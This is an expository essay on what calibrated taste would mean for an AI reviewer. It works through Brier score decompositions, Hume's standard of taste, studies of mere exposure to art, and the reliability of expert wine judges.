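# What it would mean for an AI reviewer to have calibrated taste

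## What does it mean for a judgement of quality to be calibrated?

Taste is the ability to tell better work from worse where no explicit rule settles the matter. Editors use it to choose among manuscripts, and researchers use it to decide which experiment to run. An AI reviewer is a language model that scores, ranks or accepts work such as papers, research proposals or code changes. Some AI reviewers also attach a probability to each verdict. A reviewer can rank work correctly and still be poorly calibrated, because it expresses far too much or too little confidence in its verdicts.

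Suppose an AI reviewer reads a machine-learning paper and gives it a 70% chance of being good. That figure is right if, of all the papers the reviewer gives a 70% chance, about 70 in every 100 are good. The outcome for one paper can't show whether the figure is right, because a 70% chance of being good leaves a 30% chance of being bad. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats calibration as a property of a whole population of predictions, and adds that a model can be calibrated under one way of expressing confidence but not another. The probabilities that a model assigns internally to its next word may be well calibrated while the percentages it writes out are not, or the reverse.

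Calibration also depends on the share of accepted papers in the pool. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, trained models to estimate a paper's chance of acceptance from the paper alone, and tested them on pools with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. Real conferences reject most submissions, so the same estimates are too high there. A 70% chance in an even pool is odds of 7 to 3. Correcting for a conference that accepts 30% of papers multiplies those odds by 3/7, so the calibrated estimate for the same paper falls to 50%. This correction reduced their models' average calibration error from 0.13 to between 0.02 and 0.03.

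### Five properties of a judge

Calibration is one of several things that people might mean when they call a judge good.

- *Reliability* is how closely a judge repeats his or her own verdict on the same item. A reviewer who gives a paper 8 out of 10 on Monday and 3 on Friday has little of it, a fault that expert wine judges often share.
- *Consensus* is how closely different judges agree on the same item. Two experts who scored 50 research proposals for *IdeaScientist* (2026) reached a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement.
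- *Validity* is how closely verdicts track the quality or outcome that they are supposed to track. An editor has it if the manuscripts she favours are the ones that later hold up.
- *Discrimination* is how well a judge separates good items from bad ones, whatever probabilities he or she attaches. A reviewer who gives every good paper 52% and every bad paper 51% discriminates perfectly.
- *Calibration* is the match between stated probability and observed frequency. A weather forecaster has it if rain falls on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance.

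Reliability and consensus can be measured without knowing which work was good, which makes them tempting substitutes for validity. A judge that always picked the first answer it was shown would be perfectly reliable, even though its choices would have nothing to do with quality. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges of other models' answers. Two were almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs (at least 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but still strongly favoured answers in one position, regardless of content.

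Consensus can mislead in much the same way. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three AI judges agreed with each other on scores far more than three human annotators agreed among themselves. Yet the best of the AI judges had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the human average. The human average isn't the truth either, so the study found only that the two groups disagreed. But anyone who had looked only at the AI judges could have mistaken their agreement for accuracy.

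The vocabulary varies between fields, which causes confusion. Weather forecasters use "reliability" for what machine-learning researchers call calibration. Some machine-learning papers, including *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), use "calibration" to mean discrimination, which is whether a model has more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

### The Brier score and three reviewers

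The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all items, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who gives 100% to everything that happens and 0% to everything else scores 0.

Suppose a conference receives 100 papers and accepts 30, and let acceptance stand in for quality for the moment.

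Reviewer A gives every paper a 30% chance of acceptance. The squared error is 0.7² = 0.49 for each of the 30 accepted papers and 0.3² = 0.09 for each of the 70 rejected ones, for an average of 0.21. A is perfectly calibrated because 30% of the papers were accepted, but it has no taste because it rates good and bad papers the same.

Reviewer B gives 40 papers a 60% chance of acceptance and the other 60 a 10% chance. The conference accepts 24 of the first group and 6 of the second, so both forecasts match the acceptance rates. B's Brier score is 0.15.

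Reviewer C sorts the papers into the same two piles as B, but gives 95% to the upper pile and 1% to the lower. C scores about 0.204, barely better than A. Most of that score comes from the 16 rejected papers in the upper pile, each of which has a squared error of 0.95², or about 0.90. If C had given 100% and 0% instead, the score would have been 0.22, worse than that of a reviewer who read none of the papers.

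The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula in 1973 that separates these effects, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation of it:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the overall acceptance rate multiplied by the rejection rate, or 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It depends only on the papers, so it is the same for every reviewer. Resolution measures discrimination. It is the average squared distance between each pile's acceptance rate and the overall rate, weighted by the number of papers in the pile. For B and C, it is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.06. Miscalibration is the average squared distance, weighted the same way, between the stated probability for each pile and its actual acceptance rate. For C, it is 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × (0.01 − 0.1)² ≈ 0.054.

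| Reviewer | Stated probabilities | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% for all 100 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 60% for 40, 10% for 60 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.15 |
| C | 95% for 40, 1% for 60 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.054 | 0.204 |

Calibrated taste needs both properties, and most common measures detect only one. A and B both score perfectly on calibration error. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a popular measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper outscores a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. B and C both have an AUC of 0.79, while A has 0.5, the value for pure guessing. Accuracy doesn't separate B from C either. If "above 50%" means accept, both are right on 78 papers.

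C's fault is much easier to fix than A's. Anyone with a record of C's past verdicts can turn C into B by replacing 95% with 60% and 1% with 10%. Relabelling can't help A, because its single pile contains no information about which papers are better. Zhu and Ebert state the general rule for weather forecasts, which is that statistical correction can always fix miscalibration but can't improve resolution. Besides the record, the fix requires new papers to resemble the old ones, which they may not in a fast-moving field. When Konan and colleagues trained only on papers up to 2025, their models did poorly on papers from 2026.

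Recalibration can also go wrong if calibration is the only goal. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a published method for recalibrating image classifiers. On a standard 100-class image dataset, the method removed over 90% of the miscalibration. But it also cut accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3% and more than doubled the Brier score, in effect pushing the classifiers towards Reviewer A.

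B is not a great critic either. An editor who accepted B's whole upper pile would be wrong about 16 of the 40 papers, and B's figures, though calibrated, would not show which ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes the same limit in models that answer factual questions. In its example, the model's confidence is well calibrated, but cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers. A reviewer with better taste than B would have higher resolution, up to 0.21 in this example, and could justifiably give figures closer to 0% and 100%.

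Overconfidence like C's is common among AI reviewers, as *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found, and among people. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked authors who had submitted to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, for the probability that their papers would be accepted. The median answer was 70%, but the conference accepted only 25.8% of papers. Average Brier scores were 0.40 for men and 0.44 for women, worse than the roughly 0.19 that a flat forecast of 25% would have scored. These forecasts also had a worse problem than C's. Up to 35%, they tracked the actual acceptance rate well, but above that, a higher forecast did not go with a higher chance of acceptance. Recalibration would therefore have to replace every forecast above 35% with the same number.

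### What the 70% could be a forecast of

Acceptance was a convenient stand-in for quality. The AI reviewer originally claimed that a paper had a 70% chance of being *good*. At least four different events could settle that claim, and the reviewer needs a separate probability for each.

One such event is the reviewer reaching the same verdict on a second look. Earlier studies that Norman and colleagues summarise found that language models repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time when "temperature", the setting that controls randomness in the output, was 0, and as little as 70% of the time when it was 1. An engineer can therefore change this probability by about 25 points without changing the paper. A reviewer calibrated to this event can predict how often it will repeat its verdicts, but may not be able to tell whether a paper is good.

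Another candidate is the verdict of a different expert. A figure of 70% can then be right even for a paper that everyone fully understands, because experts disagree. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the noise in a single expert's verdicts from one reading to the next, real disagreement between experts, and the AI judge's ignorance of what the experts think. Collecting more expert verdicts reduces only the judge's ignorance. If seven in ten experts favour a paper, a reviewer who knew every expert's opinion should still answer 70%.

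The verdict of a panel after discussion is a third possibility, and it needs a different probability because pooling opinions removes noise. Suppose each expert independently has a 70% chance of favouring the paper. Then a majority of three favours it 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84% of the time. These figures no longer hold exactly once the experts discuss the paper, because their opinions are no longer independent and a persuasive member could sway the group either way. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes close to this target. Its test uses pairs of AI safety research proposals, which experienced researchers scored, talking through their disagreements before revising their scores. Even then, the estimated agreement between researchers was 77%.

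Finally, "good" might mean a later outcome, such as the experiment working or other researchers building on the paper. *rTaste* (2026) refers to this sense when it describes research taste as judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will come out. Most people probably want a reviewer to judge this kind of quality, which takes the longest to check.

A reviewer can be calibrated for one of these events and poorly calibrated for another. For example, a reviewer might assign 70% to each of 100 papers. In a divided field, 70% of the experts like each paper and 30% dislike it. In a united field, the experts all like the same 70 papers and all dislike the other 30. If one randomly chosen expert judges each paper, about 70 of the verdicts will be favourable in either field, so the reviewer is calibrated for that event in both. If a very large panel decides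 by majority vote instead, it will approve 70 papers in the united field but all 100 in the divided field, where the reviewer's estimate is 30 points too low.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, found this effect in real data. They used sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people according to whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards the other. They constructed an ideal predictor that gave the exact share of people who chose each label. Measured against the majority label, this predictor had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model. Its top choice always matched the majority's, so any percentage below 100 counted as underconfidence. A standard adjustment cut the ordinary model's error to 0.03, but left its predictions nearly as far as before from the real spread of human opinion.

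Baan and colleagues conclude that models should not be calibrated against the majority label when people really disagree. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that they define calibration as matching the share of annotators who chose each answer, when that share need not be the probability that the answer is correct. Both have a point, and much of the disagreement goes away once each side specifies the event whose probability it wants to estimate. An AI reviewer should be calibrated against the committee's majority if its job is to predict the committee's decision, and against the spread of opinion if its job is to convey how the field would receive a paper.

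Authors seem to distinguish a paper's quality from the committee's likely decision without being prompted. Rastogi and colleagues also asked people with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. In 7% of the comparisons, authors predicted a worse result for the paper they ranked higher. The two answers are consistent, since one question was about the committee and the other about the work.

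The same gap limits how well acceptance forecasts can predict lasting value. Konan and colleagues warn that their acceptance probability does not measure novelty or long-term impact. In a small sample of papers from one 2025 conference, its correlation with later citations was about 0.25, roughly the same as for human reviewers' scores. Someone could recalibrate the model to forecast citations instead, but because the correlation is so weak, most of its calibrated probabilities would have to be close to the base rate, not far from where Reviewer A started.

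## Is there anything for a judgement of quality to be right about?

A forecast of acceptance or citations can turn out to be true, but it is less obvious that "this paper is good" can be true. If that only means "I like this paper", an AI reviewer can still predict who will like it, but has nothing further to get right. Philosophers have argued about this question mostly in relation to poems and paintings, and they usually start from David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757).

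### Hume's case for a standard

Hume wants a rule that can reconcile people's different feelings about a work, or at least a decision that confirms one feeling and condemns another. He begins with the argument against there being either. An opinion about a matter of fact refers to something outside the mind, so if a thousand people hold different opinions about it, only one can be true. But a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand readers can feel differently about one poem without anyone being mistaken, just as nobody is mistaken when a dish tastes bitter to him. Hume accepts much of this argument, and later repeats in his own voice that beauty is not a quality in objects but belongs to the feelings of the person who perceives them.

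But nobody consistently treats all tastes as equal. Hume observed that people remember this principle only when two works are close in merit. He thought calling John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, the equal of Milton was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. He was just as confident that Joseph Addison was superior to John Bunyan, but Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* now has far more readers than anything by Addison. If later readers are the test, Hume was right about Milton and wrong about Addison, despite being nearly certain of both.

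Hume appeals to experience to explain how some feelings can be better guides than others. He thinks the rules of good writing can't be proved from first principles and are generalisations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages. A work can please despite breaking them. The Italian poet Ariosto tells incoherent stories, but readers enjoy his clear, inventive language. If they enjoyed the incoherence itself, Hume thinks critics would have to stop calling it a fault. The generalisations hold because human minds work alike, so certain qualities tend to please anyone whose faculties are in order. A man with a fever can't judge flavours, and most readers have some lesser defect that impairs their judgement of writing.

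Hume illustrates the point with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask with a good reputation. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. The onlookers laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume calls the kinsmen's ability delicacy, the power to detect every ingredient of a mixture, even in tiny amounts. They had it before anyone found the key, but the key made it easier to prove. In criticism, Hume says, general rules serve the same purpose as the key. A good critic can show a bad critic a principle that the bad critic already accepts in obvious cases, and then show that it applies to the case where he felt nothing.

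The kinsmen disagreed with each other and were both right, so anyone scoring them on consensus would have marked both down. But the key found in the cask proves less than Hume needs, because it confirms that the wine had touched leather and iron, but not that the wine was otherwise good or that leather makes wine worse. Two judges could detect the same ingredients and value them differently, and Hume can then appeal only to the similarity of human minds.

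Delicacy is one of Hume's five marks of a true judge. Another is practice, which includes returning to a work several times, because a first reading brings a "flutter or hurry of thought". The judge must also have compared works of varying quality, since someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire them. He must be free of prejudice, which means forgetting any friendship or rivalry with the author and adopting the viewpoint of the work's intended audience. He also needs good sense to see how well the parts of a work serve its purpose, whether that is to persuade, instruct or please. Such people are rare, and for Hume their "joint verdict" is the true standard of taste.

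Hume meant that standard to leave some questions open. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong. Hume thinks that differences of temperament, and many differences of custom, are blameless and that no standard can settle them. Commentators also disagree about what his standard is. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, finds hints of several in the essay, including a rule, a decision, an ideal spectator and the test of time, which is whether a work's reputation survives changes of fashion. These could lead to different verdicts on the same work.

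### The circularity objection and the test of time

Hume himself asks how anyone could tell true judges from pretenders. If true judges are the people who admire good works, and good works are the ones true judges admire, then any group of critics who admire the same works would count as true judges.

He replies that whether someone has good sense, a delicate imagination, or a prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. This reply works better for some of the marks than for others. An experimenter could test delicacy by adding traces of leather to wine, and prejudice by swapping the authors' names on manuscripts. Comparison is harder to test, because Hume wants the judge to know the works "admired in different ages", and someone must already have picked those works. None of these tests would show whether people with all five marks agree with each other. Hume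 expects them to, but he offers little evidence beyond the fame of a few classical authors.

The test of time avoids the circle by identifying good works without relying on critics. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased them in Paris and London. Authority, envy and fashion can raise or lower a book's reputation for a while. But these influences change from one age to the next, so a work that stays admired through the changes probably owes its reputation to something in the work itself. Critics who respond to such works have shown that they can recognise quality.

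The philosopher Noël Carroll has objected that this makes the judges redundant, since we can already tell which works are good by which have lasted. That would be fair if lasting reputations formed quickly, but they take centuries, and someone has to choose among this year's books. The old works serve as a test set, and a critic's record on them is evidence about her verdicts on new ones, provided the new works resemble the old. Recalibration depends on the same condition. A critic can also pass the test by repeating received opinion, since everyone knows that Homer is supposed to be great.

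### Why care what ideal critics like?

Jerrold Levinson, a philosopher of art, argued in "Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem" (2002) that there is a more serious difficulty than the circle. Suppose everyone agrees on who the true judges are, and those judges all prefer one painter while an ordinary viewer prefers another. Their verdict is a fact about them, and it isn't clear why it should give the viewer, who already enjoys the other painter, any reason to change his preference.

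Levinson's answer relies on the test of time. If a work goes on pleasing people across centuries and cultures, it can evidently give unusually rewarding experiences. Ideal critics are people able to appreciate such works fully. When they recommend another work, that is evidence that it would also reward others who developed the same capacities. On this account, critics guide people to better experiences, but nobody has a duty to obey them.

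This seems right for someone willing to put in the effort, and weaker for everyone else. Hume mentions in passing a drawback of the training, which is that a person used to the best work finds far worse work painful. Levinson later worried that if everyone strove to become an ideal critic, people might lose the personal tastes that make them individuals. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* rejects his solutions, but also doubts that the problem is genuine.

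One could also treat the standard purely as a forecast, without claiming that some experiences are better than others. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste*, a personal essay that builds on Levinson, argues that people want a standard so they can predict which works will give them the most pleasure. Levinson's question then has an easy answer, because anyone would care about an accurate forecast of his own enjoyment. But the sceptic can accept all of this, since a forecast of someone's pleasure can be right or wrong even if there is no such thing as quality.

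### Familiarity and the canon

Both the escape from the circle and Levinson's answer assume that lasting reputation is evidence of merit. The psychologist James Cutting challenged that assumption in 2003 with six studies of the "mere exposure effect", people's tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, even if they don't remember seeing them.

Cutting took 132 Impressionist pictures and counted how often each appeared in the books of Cornell University's libraries, as a rough measure of how often people would have seen it. He then showed 166 students the pictures in 66 pairs, each made up of two works by the same artist with similar styles and subjects. The students preferred the more frequently reproduced picture 59% of the time, although they said they recognised fewer than 3% of the images. Children aged 6 to 9, who saw 24 of the pairs, chose it only 51% of the time, no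 better than chance.

Those results are compatible with Hume. Publishers may reproduce the better pictures more often, and Hume would not expect a six-year-old to notice what a practised adult notices. Cutting's last study is harder to reconcile with Hume's view. Over 21 lectures, he showed another class the pictures from 51 of the pairs, for about two seconds each and without comment. The class saw the rarer picture in each pair four times and the more common one once. At the end, 116 students chose the more common picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the first study. The pictures were the same, so their merit can't account for the nine-point drop. The two classes were two years apart and were not randomly assigned groups, but the shift went the same way in 41 of 50 pairs.

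Hume's joint verdict offers little protection against an influence like this. Pooling judges' opinions cancels the errors that differ between them but amplifies whatever they have in common. In Cutting's first study, individual students chose the more familiar picture 59% of the time, while the class as a whole favoured it in 48 of 64 pairs (75%). Some of that preference may reflect merit, but to the extent that it reflects exposure, a larger panel would have made the bias look more like agreement instead of correcting it.

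In *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, Sackris draws a sceptical conclusion from this and similar research. He allows that some works may really be better than others, but argues that people can't tell whether their verdicts respond to the work or to something outside it, so they can't be confident about fine distinctions, such as which of two good films is the masterpiece. Cutting is more cautious. In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, he denies that he rejects artistic quality. He left it out of his account because he had no idea how to measure it. He lists exposure as one of six influences on a canon, along with others such as early purchases by collectors and publicity from museums.

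### Does bad art get worse with exposure?

If familiarity were all that mattered, people would come to like bad paintings too. Meskin, Phelan and colleagues tested this in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), using 48 landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter whom many critics despise, and 12 paintings by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. They showed the paintings to 57 students during seven weeks of classes, some once and others several times. The students then rated all 60 on a 10-point scale, as did a control group that had not seen them in class.

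The control group rated the Kinkades 5.8 on average, and the exposed group rated them 4.92. For Millais the averages were 5.22 and 5.67, a rise that was not statistically significant. Meskin and colleagues concluded that repeated viewing helps people see what is wrong with a bad picture. In *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), Meskin compared this to drinking a badly made ale, whose faults may not be noticeable at the first sip but are after a few drinks. Hume had made almost the same prediction when he described a florid, superficial beauty that pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. That would also explain why the control group liked the Kinkades more than the Millais paintings.

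The evidence is weaker than that summary suggests. A significant fall for one painter and a non-significant rise for the other do not establish that exposure affected them differently. Sackris points out that Meskin and colleagues found no significant interaction between exposure and the quality of the art. Within the exposed group, students gave lower ratings to the pictures they had seen most often by either painter, though the difference was not significant for Millais. Cutting also objects that one bad artist can't represent all bad art, and that a proper test needs at least two good artists and two bad ones. Students may also have grown bored with Kinkade, since they saw four times as many of his pictures as Millais's.

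A finding in Mrkva and Van Boven's *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* might reconcile the two sets of results. In their experiments, exposure increased liking on the whole but also made evaluations more extreme, so a mild dislike could grow stronger. But this doesn't fit the Kinkade averages very well. The control group's average of 5.8 was slightly above the middle of the scale, so more extreme evaluations should have produced a higher average, not a lower one.

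*How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) proposes repeated viewing as a rough test of quality. The researchers report that they considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as an example of bad art in a follow-up, but dropped him because his work grew on them. The circularity objection applies here, because if researchers remove every "bad" painter whose work improves with exposure, the painters who remain will tend to confirm that bad art gets worse with exposure.

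### Choosing between an artist and a chimpanzee

Hawley-Dolan and Winner (2011), in *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art*, tested whether people are sensitive to quality in abstract art, which many people doubt. They showed 72 undergraduates pairs of similar-looking paintings, one by an abstract expressionist such as Mark Rothko and the other by a child, monkey, gorilla, chimpanzee or elephant. The students said which they liked more and which was the better work. Some pairs were unlabelled, and the rest had labels such as "artist" or "child", which were sometimes swapped.

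Students with no training in art preferred the professional's painting 56% of the time, and art students preferred it 62% of the time. Both groups also tended to judge it the better work. They still favoured the professional's work when its label attributed it to a child or an animal, so they weren't simply deferring to the word "artist". According to National Geographic's *A child couldn't paint that*, when students explained their choices, they speculated about what the painter had been trying to do and saw more intention in the professional works.

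This is decent evidence that people respond to something in the paintings, but 56% is a small margin over chance, about the size of Cutting's exposure effect. Students may have seen many Rothkos on posters and very few paintings by elephants, and reversing the labels would not remove the advantage of familiarity. Being by a famous painter is also not the same as being good. Forgeries test a separate question, whether experts can identify the author at all.

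### Eight histories of the same songs

The test of time is hard to check because nobody can rerun the last two thousand years to see whether Homer comes out on top again. But Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) did something similar on a small scale. As Sackris recounts, they recruited over 14,000 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they wanted. One group could not see what anyone else had done. The researchers divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where each participant could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

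In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than in the independent group, which did not have this information. Different songs rose to the top in different worlds. The researchers measured a song's quality by its success in the independent group. By that measure, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Sackris writes that reaching the top of the charts did not correlate with quality. That goes further than the passage he quotes from the original paper, where Salganik and colleagues report a positive correlation on average, with widely varying outcomes for songs of the same quality.

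This experiment defines quality as popularity among listeners who chose alone, so it can't show whether those listeners had any taste. It does show how much success can depend on early luck. Hume treats Homer's success in Athens, Rome, Paris and London as separate trials, but readers in Paris and London had inherited Homer's reputation from Rome, which had inherited it from Greece. Those readers were more like late arrivals in one of the experiment's worlds than like listeners in independent worlds. A lost work that resurfaced without its reputation and won readers again would be a cleaner test.

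### What each view would make the 70% mean

Someone who thinks verdicts only express preference can still want a calibrated reviewer. On that view, a 70% chance that paper X is better than paper Y means 70% of some group of readers would prefer X. The reviewer couldn't tell the other 30% that they have missed something, and would have to name the group. In the abstract-art experiment, a forecast of 56% would have been right for the untrained students and too low for the art students.

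Another target is Hume's joint verdict, the decision of a panel of qualified people who have read both papers carefully and put aside their rivalries. Whoever picks the panel must judge its members' qualifications without considering whether they agree with the reviewer. Even an ideal panel would split over blameless differences, such as a preference for theory over experiment, and the reviewer should report the split.

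If the target is the test of time, the 70% is a forecast of how people will regard the work in twenty or fifty years. The music experiment implies that such forecasts should often be less confident than judgements of merit. Suppose a reviewer knows that a song is among the best, and that songs this good become hits in four out of eight worlds. The reviewer's calibrated forecast of a hit is then 50%. Better taste would not raise that number, because the remaining uncertainty is about other people's early choices. The same caution applies to using citations as a training signal.

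Judgements of research, unlike judgements of poetry, can often be checked against facts, such as whether a proof contains an error or an experiment replicates. Even a thorough sceptic about taste has to agree that a reviewer who gives a 70% chance of failed replication can be right or wrong. It makes sense to state as much of a verdict as possible in claims that can be checked this way. The rest, such as whether the question was worth asking, is still open to every objection people have raised against Hume's account of taste.

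The sceptics and Hume also disagree less than they seem to. Sackris accepts coarse judgements, such as that a trained artist paints better than he does, and Hume admits that the equality of tastes seems plausible when two works are nearly equal. A calibrated reviewer can respect both points by being close to 99% confident that Milton is better than Ogilby, and close to 50% confident that the first of two competent papers on the same subject is better than the second. Hume's confidence about Addison suggests that it is hard to tell which kind of comparison one is making.

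## How consistent are expert wine judges?

In Hume's story, nobody could tell whether the two tasters were right until someone emptied the cask. Testing whether a taster agrees with himself is easier, because an organiser can pour him the same wine more than once without telling him. Robert Hodgson, a retired professor and winemaker, ran this test at the California State Fair's wine competition every year from 2005 to 2008 and reported the results in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008).

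### One bottle, three glasses

Hodgson gave each of the fair's four-judge panels a sequence of 30 wines. Some wines appeared three times, poured from the same bottle, so differences between bottles couldn't explain why a judge's three scores differed. The cause had to be the judge or the circumstances, such as what the judge had tasted just before. Hidden duplicates would also test the consistency of AI reviewers.

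When judges were served three glasses of the same wine, about 10% of them kept their scores within a single medal range. Another 10% gave scores that ranged from Bronze to Gold, or varied even more. Judges gave all three glasses an identical score only about 18% of the time, mostly when they were rejecting the wine. They seem to have been better at recognising wines they disliked than at grading the ones they liked. Bodington (2025), in *Wine Stars & Bars*, proposes a similar "vinegar axiom", which holds that even an unskilled judge will agree with the experts about a glass of vinegar.

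One year's test is a poor way for an organiser to find consistent judges to invite back. Hodgson compared judges' consistency in 2005 with their consistency in 2006 and found a correlation of -0.01, so judges who did well one year were no more likely than anyone else to do well the next. Some judges may still be more consistent than others, because a handful of repeated wines gives only a rough measure of each judge, and two rough measures can have a correlation near zero even when the judges really do differ.

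*Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) uses a larger dataset, the scores that 54 judges gave to 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. Most judges' scores correlated strongly and positively with other judges' scores, but about 10% of judges had scores that were indistinguishable from random ones. This method measures agreement between judges, so a judge with consistent but unusual preferences could also look random.

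Hodgson also analysed whole panels, using a method that divides the variation in scores among its possible sources. The wine was the only significant factor in 30 of 65 panels, and both the wine and the judge were significant in another 15. In the other 20 panels, almost a third of the total, the wine was not a significant factor, though with so few repeated wines the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

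Consistent differences in how harshly judges score are the least worrying of these problems, because a judge who takes four points off every wine still ranks the wines in the same order. In *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, De Nicolò and Dubois (2025) propose rescaling each judge's scores to the same average and spread before combining them, which would remove these differences. Like the relabelling that turned Reviewer C into Reviewer B, rescaling corrects only how a judge uses the scale.

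### The same wines at thirteen competitions

Hodgson's next study, *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (2009), compared how the same wines did in different competitions. It examined over 4,000 wines, of which 2,440 were entered in more than three competitions. Of those 2,440, 47% won at least one Gold medal, but 84% of the Gold winners received no award in at least one other competition. The average correlation between competitions was 0.11.

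Even moderately noisy judging would produce a figure like 84%, since a wine with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing at each of four other competitions has an 80% chance of getting nothing at least once. Hodgson's more damaging finding is that Golds were statistically independent, so winning one did not change a wine's chance of winning another. Chance alone can also account for the 47%, since a wine that enters five competitions with an independent 12% chance of Gold at each has a 47% chance of winning at least one. Someone forecasting a Gold at one competition from a Gold at another could do no better than state the base rate, as Reviewer A did.

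The Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow* reports that the organiser of the Los Angeles County Fair's wine contest called the findings "hogwash". A better objection is that competitions follow different rules. De Nicolò and Dubois compared five large international competitions and found that the share of entries that won medals ranged from 30% to 83%. A score of 90 earned a Gold at three of them and a Silver at the other two. But differences in strictness can't explain why Golds at different competitions would be independent of each other, because if all judges ranked the wines in the same order, any wine that won a Gold at a strict competition would also win one at a lenient competition.

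### How reliability limits validity

Robert Ashton reviewed published studies of wine judges in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (2012). The average correlation was 0.50 between a judge's repeated ratings of the same wines (reliability) and 0.34 between different judges' ratings (consensus). The figures for meteorologists were 0.91 and 0.75, though meteorologists have the advantage of shared measurements and prompt feedback.

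Reliability sets a ceiling on validity. Suppose each score is the sum of a stable part, which the judge would repeat on another tasting, and random noise. Reliability is then the stable part's share of the variation in scores. Noise can't track quality, so only the stable part can. Writing *T* for the stable part,

validity = (correlation of *T* with quality) × √reliability

Validity, the correlation between a judge's scores and quality, can't exceed the square root of reliability. For wine judges that limit is √0.50, or about 0.71, and a judge would reach it only if their stable opinions matched quality perfectly. The real figure is probably lower, since stable opinions can be wrong.

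The gap between the two wine averages gives an estimate of how much judges differ in personal taste. A judge's consistency with himself reflects both the opinions he shares with other judges and his own stable taste, while agreement between judges reflects only the shared opinions. On this simple model, about 34% of the variation in a typical judge's scores is shared opinion, 16% is stable personal taste and 50% is noise. The averages come from different studies, so the split is rough, but it suggests that most disagreement between wine judges comes from judges' inconsistency with themselves rather than from the differences in taste that Hume considered blameless.

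These correlations also show how far to discount a single score. Suppose a judge scores a wine 10 points above average. The best guess for the same judge's score on a second tasting is 5 points above average. The best guess for another judge's score is 3.4 points above average, if the two judges' scores have a similar spread. A reader who expects 10 points again makes the same mistake as Reviewer C.

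Correlations can be hard to picture, so the table below converts each one into the chance that two sets of scores put a random pair of items in the same order. The conversion assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which makes this chance ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation between the two sets.

| | Wine judges | Meteorologists |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Consensus | 0.34 | 0.75 |
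| Highest possible validity for one judge | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Chance that one judge orders a pair the same way twice | 67% | 86% |
| Chance that two judges order a pair the same way | 61% | 77% |

Coin flips would agree 50% of the time, so two experienced wine judges choosing between two random wines do only modestly better.

### How much does a panel help?

Competitions use panels because averaging cancels noise. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result from the theory of mental tests, gives the size of the benefit. If individual judges correlate with each other at *r*, the averages of two comparable panels of *k* judges should correlate at

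*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Averaging the scores of *k* judges leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance from everything else by *k*. With Ashton's consensus of 0.34, a panel of four should have a reliability of 4 × 0.34 / (1 + 3 × 0.34), or about 0.67, and a panel of nine should reach 0.82.

If individual errors are independent, the same formula predicts how well a panel's average will repeat. Lawless and colleagues tested this with six wine judges whose individual reliability was 0.53. The formula predicts 0.87 for the average of all six, and they observed 0.90. A panel's average can therefore be quite reliable even when its individual judges are mediocre.

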